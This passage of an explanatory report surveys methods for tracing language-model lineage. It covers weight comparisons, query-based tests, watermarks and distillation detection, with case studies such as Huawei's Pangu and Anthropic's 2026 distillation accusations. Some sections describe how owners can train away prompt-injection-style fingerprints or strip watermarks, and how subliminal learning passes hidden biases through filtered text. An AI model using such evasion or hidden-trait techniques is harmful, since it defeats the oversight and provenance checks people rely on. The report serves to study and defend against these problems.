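The inspector would first have to know which models to include as candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list of candidates but included its grandparents, the calculation assigned one grandparent a 44% share, which reflected ancestry rather than how the model was made.

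The tool also does not compare models with different numbers of layers. It found no match for SOLAR 10.7B, which the South Korean company Upstage had openly made by expanding Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48. It would miss Dogwood for the same reason. *FNF*'s method did connect SOLAR with Mistral.

Two earlier projects, MoTHer and Model Atlas, tried to reconstruct whole family trees. The basic idea is to measure the distance between every pair of models and find the tree that connects them all with the smallest total distance. Using the single weight above, Birch is 0.0004 from Alder, Maple is 0.0008 from Alder, and Birch and Maple are 0.0012 apart, so the shortest tree links Birch and Maple through Alder. These distances don't show which model came first, so working that out takes other evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir note that both projects had trouble with undocumented merges and with distillation.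 A tree allows each model only one parent, so it can't show both of Cedar's parents.

Bin Adil and Aamir published their own graph of 55 models, with 116 links drawn from 475 comparisons. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories at the time, or about four trillion possible pairs, so building a full family tree would require a quick way to rule out most pairs first.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

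On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights that Huawei said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model several times to make a larger one that uses only some of the copies for each word.

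The accusation rested on a very simple statistic. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated how widely the weights vary (their standard deviation) in each of four attention matrices, layer by layer. This gives four curves that run from the model's first layer to its last. They rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between the two models':

| Attention matrix | Correlation of Pangu with Qwen2.5 14B |
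|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a documented parent also had almost the same curves as that parent, including one that Alibaba made by upcycling.

This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than a test on the weights themselves. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so each curve has only 48 points, each summarizing millions of weights. Unrelated models already correlate fairly strongly, probably because common training methods produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues also report correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, whose members they describe as sharing infrastructure and methods, not weights. If separately trained models can reach 0.9, 0.927 is not much of an outlier. Huawei also claims in its documentation to have trained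 on 13 trillion tokens, over 17 times as many as in Llemma's case, so nobody had checked how much the curves change over training of that length.

A second clue, reported by zhangxinyue (2025), was the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. This shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which the licence may well have allowed, but the weights could still have come from elsewhere.

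Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The lab's statement addressed the code but included no competing statistics or training logs.

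The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Nothing public has settled the dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. They cite the case as a reason for building their tool, which prints the scores of unrelated models beside every result. Under Cisco's rule for unclear evidence, Pangu and Qwen would count as unrelated for now.

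### South Korea's national model project

South Korea started a competition in June 2025 to build a national AI model. The government initially chose five teams and wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The entries were supposed to be the teams' own work, so a company could lose its place if it hid its use of a foreign base model.

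In early January 2026, Sionic AI, a Korean start-up that was not in the competition, claimed that Upstage had derived its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Sionic AI had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which control how strongly each signal passes through a layer, and found a cosine similarity of 0.99.

The number was correct but almost meaningless. The 1/√*n* rule applies to weights scattered around zero, and LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive. Take three such weights in each of two models, (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.8). The patterns are exact opposites, yet the cosine similarity is

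(0.96 + 1.00 + 0.96) ÷ (0.64 + 1.00 + 1.44) ≈ 0.95

If the inspector first subtracts each model's average, the lists become (−0.2, 0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0, −0.2), and the similarity is −1. This centred version is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Upstage responded with a public session at which it showed training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Sionic AI then withdrew its argument. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeats the comparison with the centred measure and adds two controls, INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM, and Phi, an unrelated model from Microsoft:

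| Pair | Cosine similarity | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (known fine-tune) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The figure for Solar and GLM is an average over layers, while the original 0.99 came from the best-matching layers. By the original measure, Phi, which nobody suspects of being a copy, was just as similar to GLM, so comparing one unrelated pair before publishing would have prevented the accusation.

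Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case someone had reordered them, and found no correlation between any two layers. It warns that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model and cannot settle the question alone. Upstage's training records were therefore an important part of its defence, and a company without such records would have had to wait for a better test.

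A few days later, developers found a real match in the entry from Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. Its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers for the language model, was more than 99% similar to the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder and defended this as a sensible engineering choice, because the language model was its own. The similarity was hardly in dispute, so people argued instead about whether a borrowed component made the whole model derivative. The science ministry decided that Naver's model failed the requirement for independent development and dropped the company from the competition that month.

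Upstage stayed in the programme, passing the second evaluation in August along with LG AI Research and SK Telecom (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The government has since planned a separate, larger programme for frontier models, and Nam says officials are questioning their original design. Lee (2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*) expects the ministry to choose two finalists in February 2027.

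## Testing lineage through queries alone

Outsiders can't compare weights that a company keeps private. The hospital can only send messages to Elm and read the replies, and Cursor's customers had the same limited access to Composer 2. A tester in that position has to use a black-box test, judging from the model's text answers alone whether it still behaves like a suspected ancestor. Some services also return the probability the model gave to each possible next token, which gives the tester far more information per query.

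### Agreement with unrelated models

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's habits alone, so a fine-tune tends to continue a sentence much as its parent would. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this. It needs *control models*, which are models of similar ability that are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. To find out whether a service runs on a descendant of Alder, a tester would do the following:

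1. Collect about 3,000 short sentence openings that could continue in many ways.
2. Send each one to the suspect, to Alder and to every control model, and record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with Alder, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. Check that the agreement with Alder is significantly higher than the agreement with every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Suppose that over 1,000 openings the suspect agrees with Alder 62% of the time and with the closest control 54% of the time. The standard test for two proportions gives

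*z* = (0.62 − 0.54) ÷ √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.6

A gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in 7,000 tests. Correcting for the number of controls keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two sets totaling more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the links the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true links.

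Using more openings raised recall but lowered precision. If the gap in the example were only two percentage points, a test with 1,000 openings could not distinguish it from chance, but one with 10,000 could. Even a real gap of that size would not prove shared lineage, because two unrelated models can also be a little more alike than most.

The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a mixed set that included medical and coding models. A tester who compared Birch only with general-purpose controls might mistake its ordinary medical vocabulary for evidence that it descends from another medical model. A tester could also miss a real link by picking a control that secretly descends from Alder, because that control would raise the baseline. Avoiding this requires knowing the controls' lineage,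 which is undeclared for many models on Hugging Face.

Even good controls may not prevent a false match when two developers train on the same text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports applying the test to two models from Pythia, a research family. Their developers had trained them separately on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for one. The two models agreed on 80% of prompts. One of the first model's actual fine-tunes agreed with it on only 77%, and the closest control on 65%. The test result would have indicated that the two models were related, with a *p*-value below 0.00001. The prompts came from the models' probable training text, which may have raised the agreement, so the case is somewhat harsher than the original design. But rival companies also train on many of the same web pages, and extra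 queries would only make this kind of error look more certain.

### A set of possible ancestors

Cedar has two parents and a grandparent, so a test that returns only the closest match would miss most of its lineage. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, instead return a set of candidates. The tester supplies a list of possible ancestors, a large collection of prompts and a confidence level, such as 95%. The procedure then repeats these steps:

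1. Measure how much the suspect's answers differ from each candidate's, and find the closest candidate.
2. For every prompt, shuffle the scores among the candidates. Do this 1,000 times and note how close the closest candidate comes each time.
3. If no more than 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate as close as the real one, move that candidate into the set and start again with the rest.
4. Stop when none of the remaining candidates stands out.

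The unrelated models on the list therefore act as the controls.

Given enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This guarantee limits missed ancestors but not false accusations, since a set containing every candidate would also satisfy it. The proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. Alder would normally be further from Cedar than Birch and Maple are, so the guarantee might not cover it. An unrelated model with similar training data could be closer to Cedar than Alder is. The proof therefore applies only to resemblance between models, and only experiments can show how well resemblance tracks descent.

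Qiu and colleagues experimented with 455 models of up to about 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included a model that wasn't an ancestor. The researchers identified the true parents from the base-model field on Hugging Face, so the results depend partly on whether uploaders filled it in honestly.

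The method needs many more queries than the agreement test. Its performance levelled off only somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts. Generating 100,000 prompts cost only $22, but the tester also has to send them to the suspect model.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the *p*-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score" that an accused company could cite in its defence. The score averaged above 0.85 when the list of candidates contained no ancestor and was close to zero when it contained one. But a high score means only that no candidate stood out, which would also happen if the true parent was missing from the list.

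### The order of the training data

A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written on again, leaving traces of the older text. Language models have something similar, because they remember passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues use these traces to test descent. Alder's maker, who knows the order in which Alder saw its training text, could run the test like this:

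1. Take a random sample of passages from the training data and note when Alder saw each one.
2. Obtain the probability that the suspect gives to each passage.
3. Adjust for how predictable the passage is to a similar but independent model, since some text is easy for any model.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the adjusted scores and the training order.

A positive correlation suggests that the suspect inherited Alder's memory of that order.

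The *p*-value is valid because developers normally shuffle their data before training. An unrelated model may predict some passages very well, but how well it predicts each passage can correlate with Alder's random training order only by chance. A standard formula gives the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation of a given size. The *p*-value remains valid even if both models trained on identical text. Unlike the independence test on weights, this test doesn't require access to the suspect model's weights.

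The two Pythia models that gave a misleading result on the agreement test illustrate the difference. The first model's scores correlated strongly with its own training order (*p* ≈ 10⁻²³) but not significantly with the other model's (*p* = 0.15).

The drawback is the amount of text the test needs, because the correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. The strength of the evidence is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of passages. For a correlation of 0.01:

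0.01 × √10,000 = 1

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

A value of 1 is easily chance, while a value of 10 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and of OLMo, another openly documented family, and got *p*-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse than their parents at predicting text. The paper is inconsistent about how much text the tests used. Its main text gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The more detailed appendix gives 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and 1 million to 5 million such passages for OLMo. The appendix's figures fit better with the paper's cost estimate of about $180, which assumes 64 million tokens at the May 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model.

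That estimate is for a service that reveals probabilities. If the service returns only text, the tester can give the model the start of a passage and check whether it produces the correct next token. With 3 million such queries, one per passage, the test still linked OLMo 7B to its own training order, with a *p*-value of 0.00016. The provider might well notice 3 million queries from one customer.

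The test can also reveal errors in a model's documentation. One popular Pythia model is labeled as trained on the deduplicated version of its training data. But its answers correlated with the order of the data in the version with duplicates (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so the label is almost certainly wrong.

Sometimes a tester has only text that somebody has published, such as a series of social media posts, and cannot query the model at all. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this:

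- **Counting shared phrases.** The tester checks whether phrases in the text match later parts of the training data more often than earlier parts. This took at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts ever post.
- **Retraining the end of the model.** Alder's maker repeats the last few per cent of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original model. A few hundred tokens can be enough. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median *p*-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. The values are also approximate, and in smaller experiments the method stopped working after fairly modest fine-tuning.

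A regulator can't run any of these versions on Alder unless Alder's maker discloses at least part of its training order, which many companies would refuse to do. A dishonest developer could also query a rival's model and then invent a training order that fits the answers. The timestamped training logs described earlier would prevent this.

### Questions chosen for one ancestor

Random prompts waste many queries on questions that most models answer alike. A *fingerprint query* is a prompt chosen or built because one particular base model answers it unusually.

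*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method that builds its test prompts from scratch. Each prompt starts with an instruction to output a random word, followed by a string of tokens that a program adjusts until the base model slightly prefers one chosen word over another. The preference has to be slight so that an unrelated model could easily lean the other way. The tester builds one prompt for each of 300 word pairs. To check a suspect model, the tester sends it each prompt 100 times, counts which word appears more often, and compares the 300 preferences with the base model's. The tester uses known unrelated models as controls to determine how much agreement counts as suspicious.

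LLMPrint identified between 81% and 98% of the fine-tuned or quantized descendants of five base models from their text output alone, with false positive rates of at most 1.5%. Building the prompts took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, and checking each suspect model then took 28 minutes. If the service also reveals token probabilities, the check needs only 300 queries instead of 30,000 and takes 14 seconds.

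Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use ordinary exam questions instead. The method takes its name from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out who copied from whom by looking for inherited variants. It has three stages:

1. **Choose the questions.** The tester puts 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the base model and keeps those it answers wrongly and consistently, whatever order the options are in. Correct answers are no use, because every good model gives them. The tester also drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake, then keeps the best 40.
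2. **Question the suspect.** The suspect gets each of the 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time.
3. **Count the shared mistakes.** The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the base model's wrong choice.

In one illustration, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B made the same choice as the base model on 39 of 40 selected questions, while a separate Qwen model did so on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the gap narrowed to 32 versus 21.

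Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is less certain than it looks, because only 672 of the pairs were unrelated, so the cut-off allowed at most six false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues set it on the same pairs they used to measure recall. They warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation.

### Why the results are hard to compare

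The table gives each method's main results, with LLMPrint's for text access only.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Queries to the suspect | Access to the suspect | Needed from the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with controls | 90–95% | 80–90% | Not reported | 3,000 | Text | Answers |
| Model Provenance Set | 99% | 92–96% | Not reported | Up to 100,000 | Text | Answers |
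| Training order | Not reported | About 85% | Set by the tester, here about 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 to 5 million | Token probabilities | Training order |
| LLMPrint | Not reported | 81–98% | 0–1.5% | 30,000 | Text | Weights |
| Stemma | Not reported | 88% | 1% | 160, plus up to 600 to find a suitable question format | Text | Token probabilities |

The query and access columns can be compared across rows, but the error rates cannot, because the rows come from different test sets. Precision falls when a set contains more unrelated pairs, even if the test stays the same, and recall depends on how heavily developers modified the descendants. The false positive rate for the training-order test is derived mathematically, while Stemma's was measured on a few hundred pairs.

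Two groups of researchers have run several methods on the same models. Qiu and colleagues used one of Nikolić and colleagues' test sets. Zhang and colleagues used their own 770 pairs, once with plain prompts throughout and once with each model in its usual format:

| Method | Precision and recall in Qiu and colleagues' retest | Recall at 1% false positives, plain prompts | Recall at 1% false positives, usual format |
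|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with controls | 97% and 89% | 82% | 19% |
| Model Provenance Set | 99% and 92–96% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLMPrint | 92% and 97% | 8% | 7% |
| Stemma | Not tested | 90% | 88% |

In both retests, the people running the comparison had also developed the new method. Zhang and colleagues also put the competing methods at some disadvantage. They scored the agreement test on raw matches, without comparing them with those of control models. They ran LLMPrint with a third of its word pairs and a fifth of its optimisation steps, because the full version would have taken more than 240 days of processor time. LLMPrint's poor results there probably reflect the shortened version more than the method itself.

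### What can change a service's answers

The agreement test's fall from 82% to 19% is more informative, because only the prompt format changed. Chat services wrap each message in a template that the customer never sees. Qwen2.5's default template, for example, includes a statement that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Base models usually receive text without a template, so a tester who compares one with a chat service is comparing answers to different prompts.

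Service providers add their own instructions to models. Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma with 11 alternative set-ups, including one that told the model to imitate Stephen Hawking and others that added retrieved documents or more randomness. Stemma still identified 93.5% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, probably because multiple-choice answers leave little room for style. However, Elm is an appointment assistant, and its vendor may have told it to refuse questions about anything else. Stemma counts a refusal as a mismatch, so a strict filter would make Elm look unrelated to any model.

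Filters could also block LLMPrint's odd-looking prompts. Hu and colleagues tested two malicious-prompt detectors, which let through 95% and 81% of the fingerprint prompts. With only the prompts that passed, recall was almost unchanged for descendants of Llama 3 8B.

A tester also needs a reference for the suspected ancestor. If the ancestor is available only as a service, the tester can still compare answers but needs the owner's help to build an LLMPrint or Stemma fingerprint. If the owner has withdrawn the model or replaced it under the same name, the tester may have nothing to compare with. None of these experiments used a base model with more than about 20 billion weights, far fewer than Humain's model has.

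Most of the evaluations also assume that the suspect model's owner is not trying to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues explicitly exclude owners who do, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner doesn't know which questions the tester will ask. Hu and colleagues did test evasion, and found that owners who knew only the general idea of LLMPrint rarely escaped detection, while those who had the actual prompts could train the fingerprint away completely. A tester should therefore keep the questions secret, which makes it harder for an accused company to check the result.

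For the hospital, the biggest gap in these methods is distillation. They mostly test for behaviors that persist when weights are copied, and Elm contains none of Dogwood's weights.

### Planted marks and natural traits

All four approaches rely on *natural traits*, which training leaves behind unintentionally. A developer can instead plant a mark before release. For example, Alder's maker could train Alder to answer a secret phrase with eight random letters. An unrelated model would produce those letters by chance about once in 26⁸ (209 billion) attempts, so a single matching answer would be very strong evidence. The test would need no control models, and shared training data would not matter unless the phrase and its answer had leaked into it.

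Another kind of planted mark is a watermark, a subtle bias in the model's choice of words that a tester can detect statistically. Unlike a secret phrase, it can appear in ordinary text. But Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning often destroyed the base model's watermark, so the hobbyist could remove one without knowing it was there.

Planting a mark also requires changing the model, which can make it slightly worse, and copies that people have already downloaded stay unmarked. A secret phrase loses much of its value once the developer reveals it as evidence, because other owners can block it or train their models to ignore it.

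Natural traits avoid most of these problems because a tester can look for them in any published model without planning ahead. The training-order test stays valid even after the developer publishes the order, so it doesn't depend on secrecy.

Planted marks suit developers who want credit for their work, and Alder's maker might use one to enforce its licence. But a banned developer has little reason to mark its models or hand over its training order, so a government enforcing the ban would have to rely on natural traits that it can measure without the developer's help.

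## Models trained on another model's outputs

Elm received only text from Dogwood, in the form of answers about fasting before blood tests and moving appointments to Thursday. Readers would see ordinary sentences that a receptionist, or hundreds of other models, could have written.

An investigator therefore has to prove that the vendor gathered a particular model's answers and trained on them. Elm's answers may offer hints. The log of the teacher model's answers and who received them, along with Elm's training data, would be better evidence, but different companies usually hold those two records.

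### Permitted, forbidden and accidental copying

Much distillation is open and lawful. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six models made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. Each of the six derives its weights from Qwen or Llama and its training examples from R1, but a comparison of weights would reveal only the link to Qwen or Llama. Since Llama 3.1, Meta's licence has let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but it requires them to signal that lineage by starting the name of any such model they distribute with "Llama".

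Other providers are stricter. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models and Anthropic forbids such use without permission. Western researchers also use other companies' models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini.

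A developer can also train on another model's answers without meaning to. DeepSeek made this defence in September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It said that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pretraining. Outsiders would find this claim hard to disprove.

A model can learn from another model's grades without seeing any of its text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades to train a model to give answers that Claude would score highly. The training data need not contain any of Claude's phrases, so a test that looks for them might find nothing.

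### Style, grammar and shared mistakes

Models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. They then trained two unrelated base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the makers' own chat versions of these models apart 96.5% of the time, but its accuracy was only 59.8% for the versions trained on ChatGPT's writing, when guessing would give 50%.

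The experiment shows that students pick up their teacher's style. But the two students also resembled each other, although neither had learned from the other. An investigator who finds that Elm sounds like Dogwood therefore can't conclude that one learned from the other, because both may have learned from a third model.

Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, applied the idea to a real dispute in March 2025. Its classifiers attributed 74.2% of the DeepSeek R1 texts they examined to OpenAI. They matched almost none of the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4 to any model family they could identify, which Copyleaks took as a sign of independent training. But Microsoft had disclosed that Phi-4 relied heavily on synthetic data and had called GPT-4 the model's teacher. The method apparently missed this link, so its failure to find a match for any other model is little evidence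 that the model was trained independently.

Grammar may be more reliable than vocabulary for identifying a model's teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Somin Wadhwa and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of several teachers and tried to work out which teacher each model had. Shared sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective, noun, preposition, noun", were better evidence than shared phrases, which were unreliable. But the method picks from a list of candidates, so it can select the wrong teacher if the right one is missing.

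Shared mistakes are also weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs, because they are common across models. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would coincide about a third of the time. A model's statements about its own identity are even weaker evidence. When DeepSeek's V3 launched, it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which could come from distillation or from web pages containing ChatGPT conversations.

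Qin Shi and colleagues (2025) designed a test for an investigator who has the student's weights and can query the teacher. It clearly outperformed earlier methods on models that classify or generate images, but it may not carry over to text models.

These distillation tests all lack clean controls. Researchers can measure a weight test's false positive rate by training models from separate random weights, so that they know the models are unrelated. For a distillation test, they would need modern models that were certainly never trained on text from ChatGPT or Claude, and hardly any developer can guarantee that. Until someone builds a large enough set of such models, a regulator could use stylistic resemblance to choose which vendors to question, but should not penalise anyone based on it.

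### Watermarks that pass to the student

The provider of a teacher model can do better by watermarking its text in advance. A common method uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves before each new word. The model then slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words.

A student trained on this text learns some of the bias, because it sees the favoured combinations more often. Suppose that 51% of Elm's words are green, where an unmarked model would produce 50%. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of words examined:

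(0.51 − 0.50) × √10,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2

(0.51 − 0.50) × √100,000 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 6.3

Chance would produce the first result about once in 44 tests, and the second less than once in a billion.

A model trained on watermarked text can retain detectable traces of the watermark, an effect Tom Sander and colleagues call radioactivity. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), they fine-tuned a model on instructions and answers, only some of which were watermarked. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, they could detect this training with a *p*-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the text was watermarked. This is far stronger evidence than similar style, because the watermark key is random and a model that wasn't exposed to the watermarked text would match it only by chance.

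A determined copier can avoid detection. Leyi Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a student model could learn from a watermarked teacher without keeping the watermark if its developer had the training text reworded first or corrected the watermark's bias afterwards. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) strengthens the mark by choosing the words that a student is most likely to absorb, with less damage to the quality of the answers. That should help against careless copiers but may not help against someone who rewords all the training text.

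A provider could also use chance in another way. For each question it writes two equally good answers, sends one at random and keeps the other secret. If a suspect model never trained on the answers that went out, it has no reason to find them more probable than the secret ones. Suppose it prefers the sent version for 52% of 10,000 questions:

(0.52 − 0.50) × √10,000 ÷ 0.5 = 4

This would happen by chance in about one in 30,000 tests, however much other AI-written text was in the model's training data. Saksham Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar scheme in which dataset owners publish one reworded version of their data and keep others private. It worked even when the published text made up less than 0.001% of a model's training data. The test requires the suspected model's token probabilities. It also can't establish who collected the answers, since a customer might have posted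 them online.

### Traits that travel through lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs don't mention it. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

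The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not give Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B the same preference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same initial weights, were an exception and passed traits to each other.

A simplified version of the paper's proof explains why the base matters. Let *Δ* be the change in the base model's weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how each weight affects the numbers the model writes. The teacher's numbers then differ from the untrained student's by about *JΔ*. One small training step of size *η*, which makes the student imitate those numbers, changes its weights by *ηJᵀJΔ*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

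*Δ* · (*ηJᵀJΔ*) = *η* × |*JΔ*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it towards the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, *Δ* no longer describes the difference between the two models, so the argument fails.

This effect is of limited use to a tracer. Alder's maker could plant a harmless preference in Alder and look for it in students, even ones trained on carefully filtered answers. But the preference would pass mainly to models built on Alder, and comparing weights finds those more directly. Elm started from random weights, so it would not pick up the preference this way. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) also found the effect fragile, since rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

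The finding matters more for security. If someone fine-tunes Alder on answers from a compromised descendant of Alder, a hidden bias could pass to the new model through text that passes every filter. A buyer who learns that a model's teacher and base are related has reason to test the model more thoroughly.

### What the provider's logs contain

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see who is using it, and the most serious accusations of 2026 are based on that information. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

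Anthropic first had to recognise that its model's outputs were being collected. A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations look suspicious when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and target the same skill. Anthropic then had to link the accounts to a company, using network addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Anthropic says this data led to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

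Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusation to seven Chinese companies. The rows below cover different periods, so they do not rank the companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
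| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; accused of running a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; accused of buying transcripts |

These traffic counts don't directly show how much the exchanges influenced a model. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of what V3 trained on. But developers can use a small set late in training, when it has much more influence. In one project covered by the Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on only 10,750 examples, built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1.

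Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least part of the exchanges for training. If so, anyone who ran a query test on one of these services may have been testing Claude if their requests were among those forwarded. The result would have looked like extremely strong evidence that the company's model descended from Claude, but it would have provided no information about the company's own weights.

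Resellers make it harder to link an account to a developer, because Anthropic's logs show only the reseller. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. Resellers fund the discount partly by exploiting free sign-up credits and selling logs of their customers' conversations to model makers. Some also charge for a leading model but send the request to a cheaper one, so a laboratory that buys "Claude" transcripts may be training on another model's outputs. Anthropic also found that accounts in one of Alibaba's pools had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

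If Anthropic has described its logs accurately, the evidence that these companies used Claude is fairly strong, but the evidence about which models were trained on its outputs is weaker. The February post doesn't compare Claude with the accused companies' models. In September Anthropic said that harvested answers went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but outsiders can't confirm this without Alibaba's training data. The clearest case may be SenseTime, which Anthropic says used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Anthropic competes with all seven companies, and it alone holds most of the records.

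A neutral auditor could hash every answer in Anthropic's log and every example in Alibaba's training set, then count the matches without showing either company the other's text. A few hundred matches might come from the web, but a million could not. Exact matching would miss reworded answers, so the auditor would also need a looser comparison. Alibaba would also have to agree to take part.

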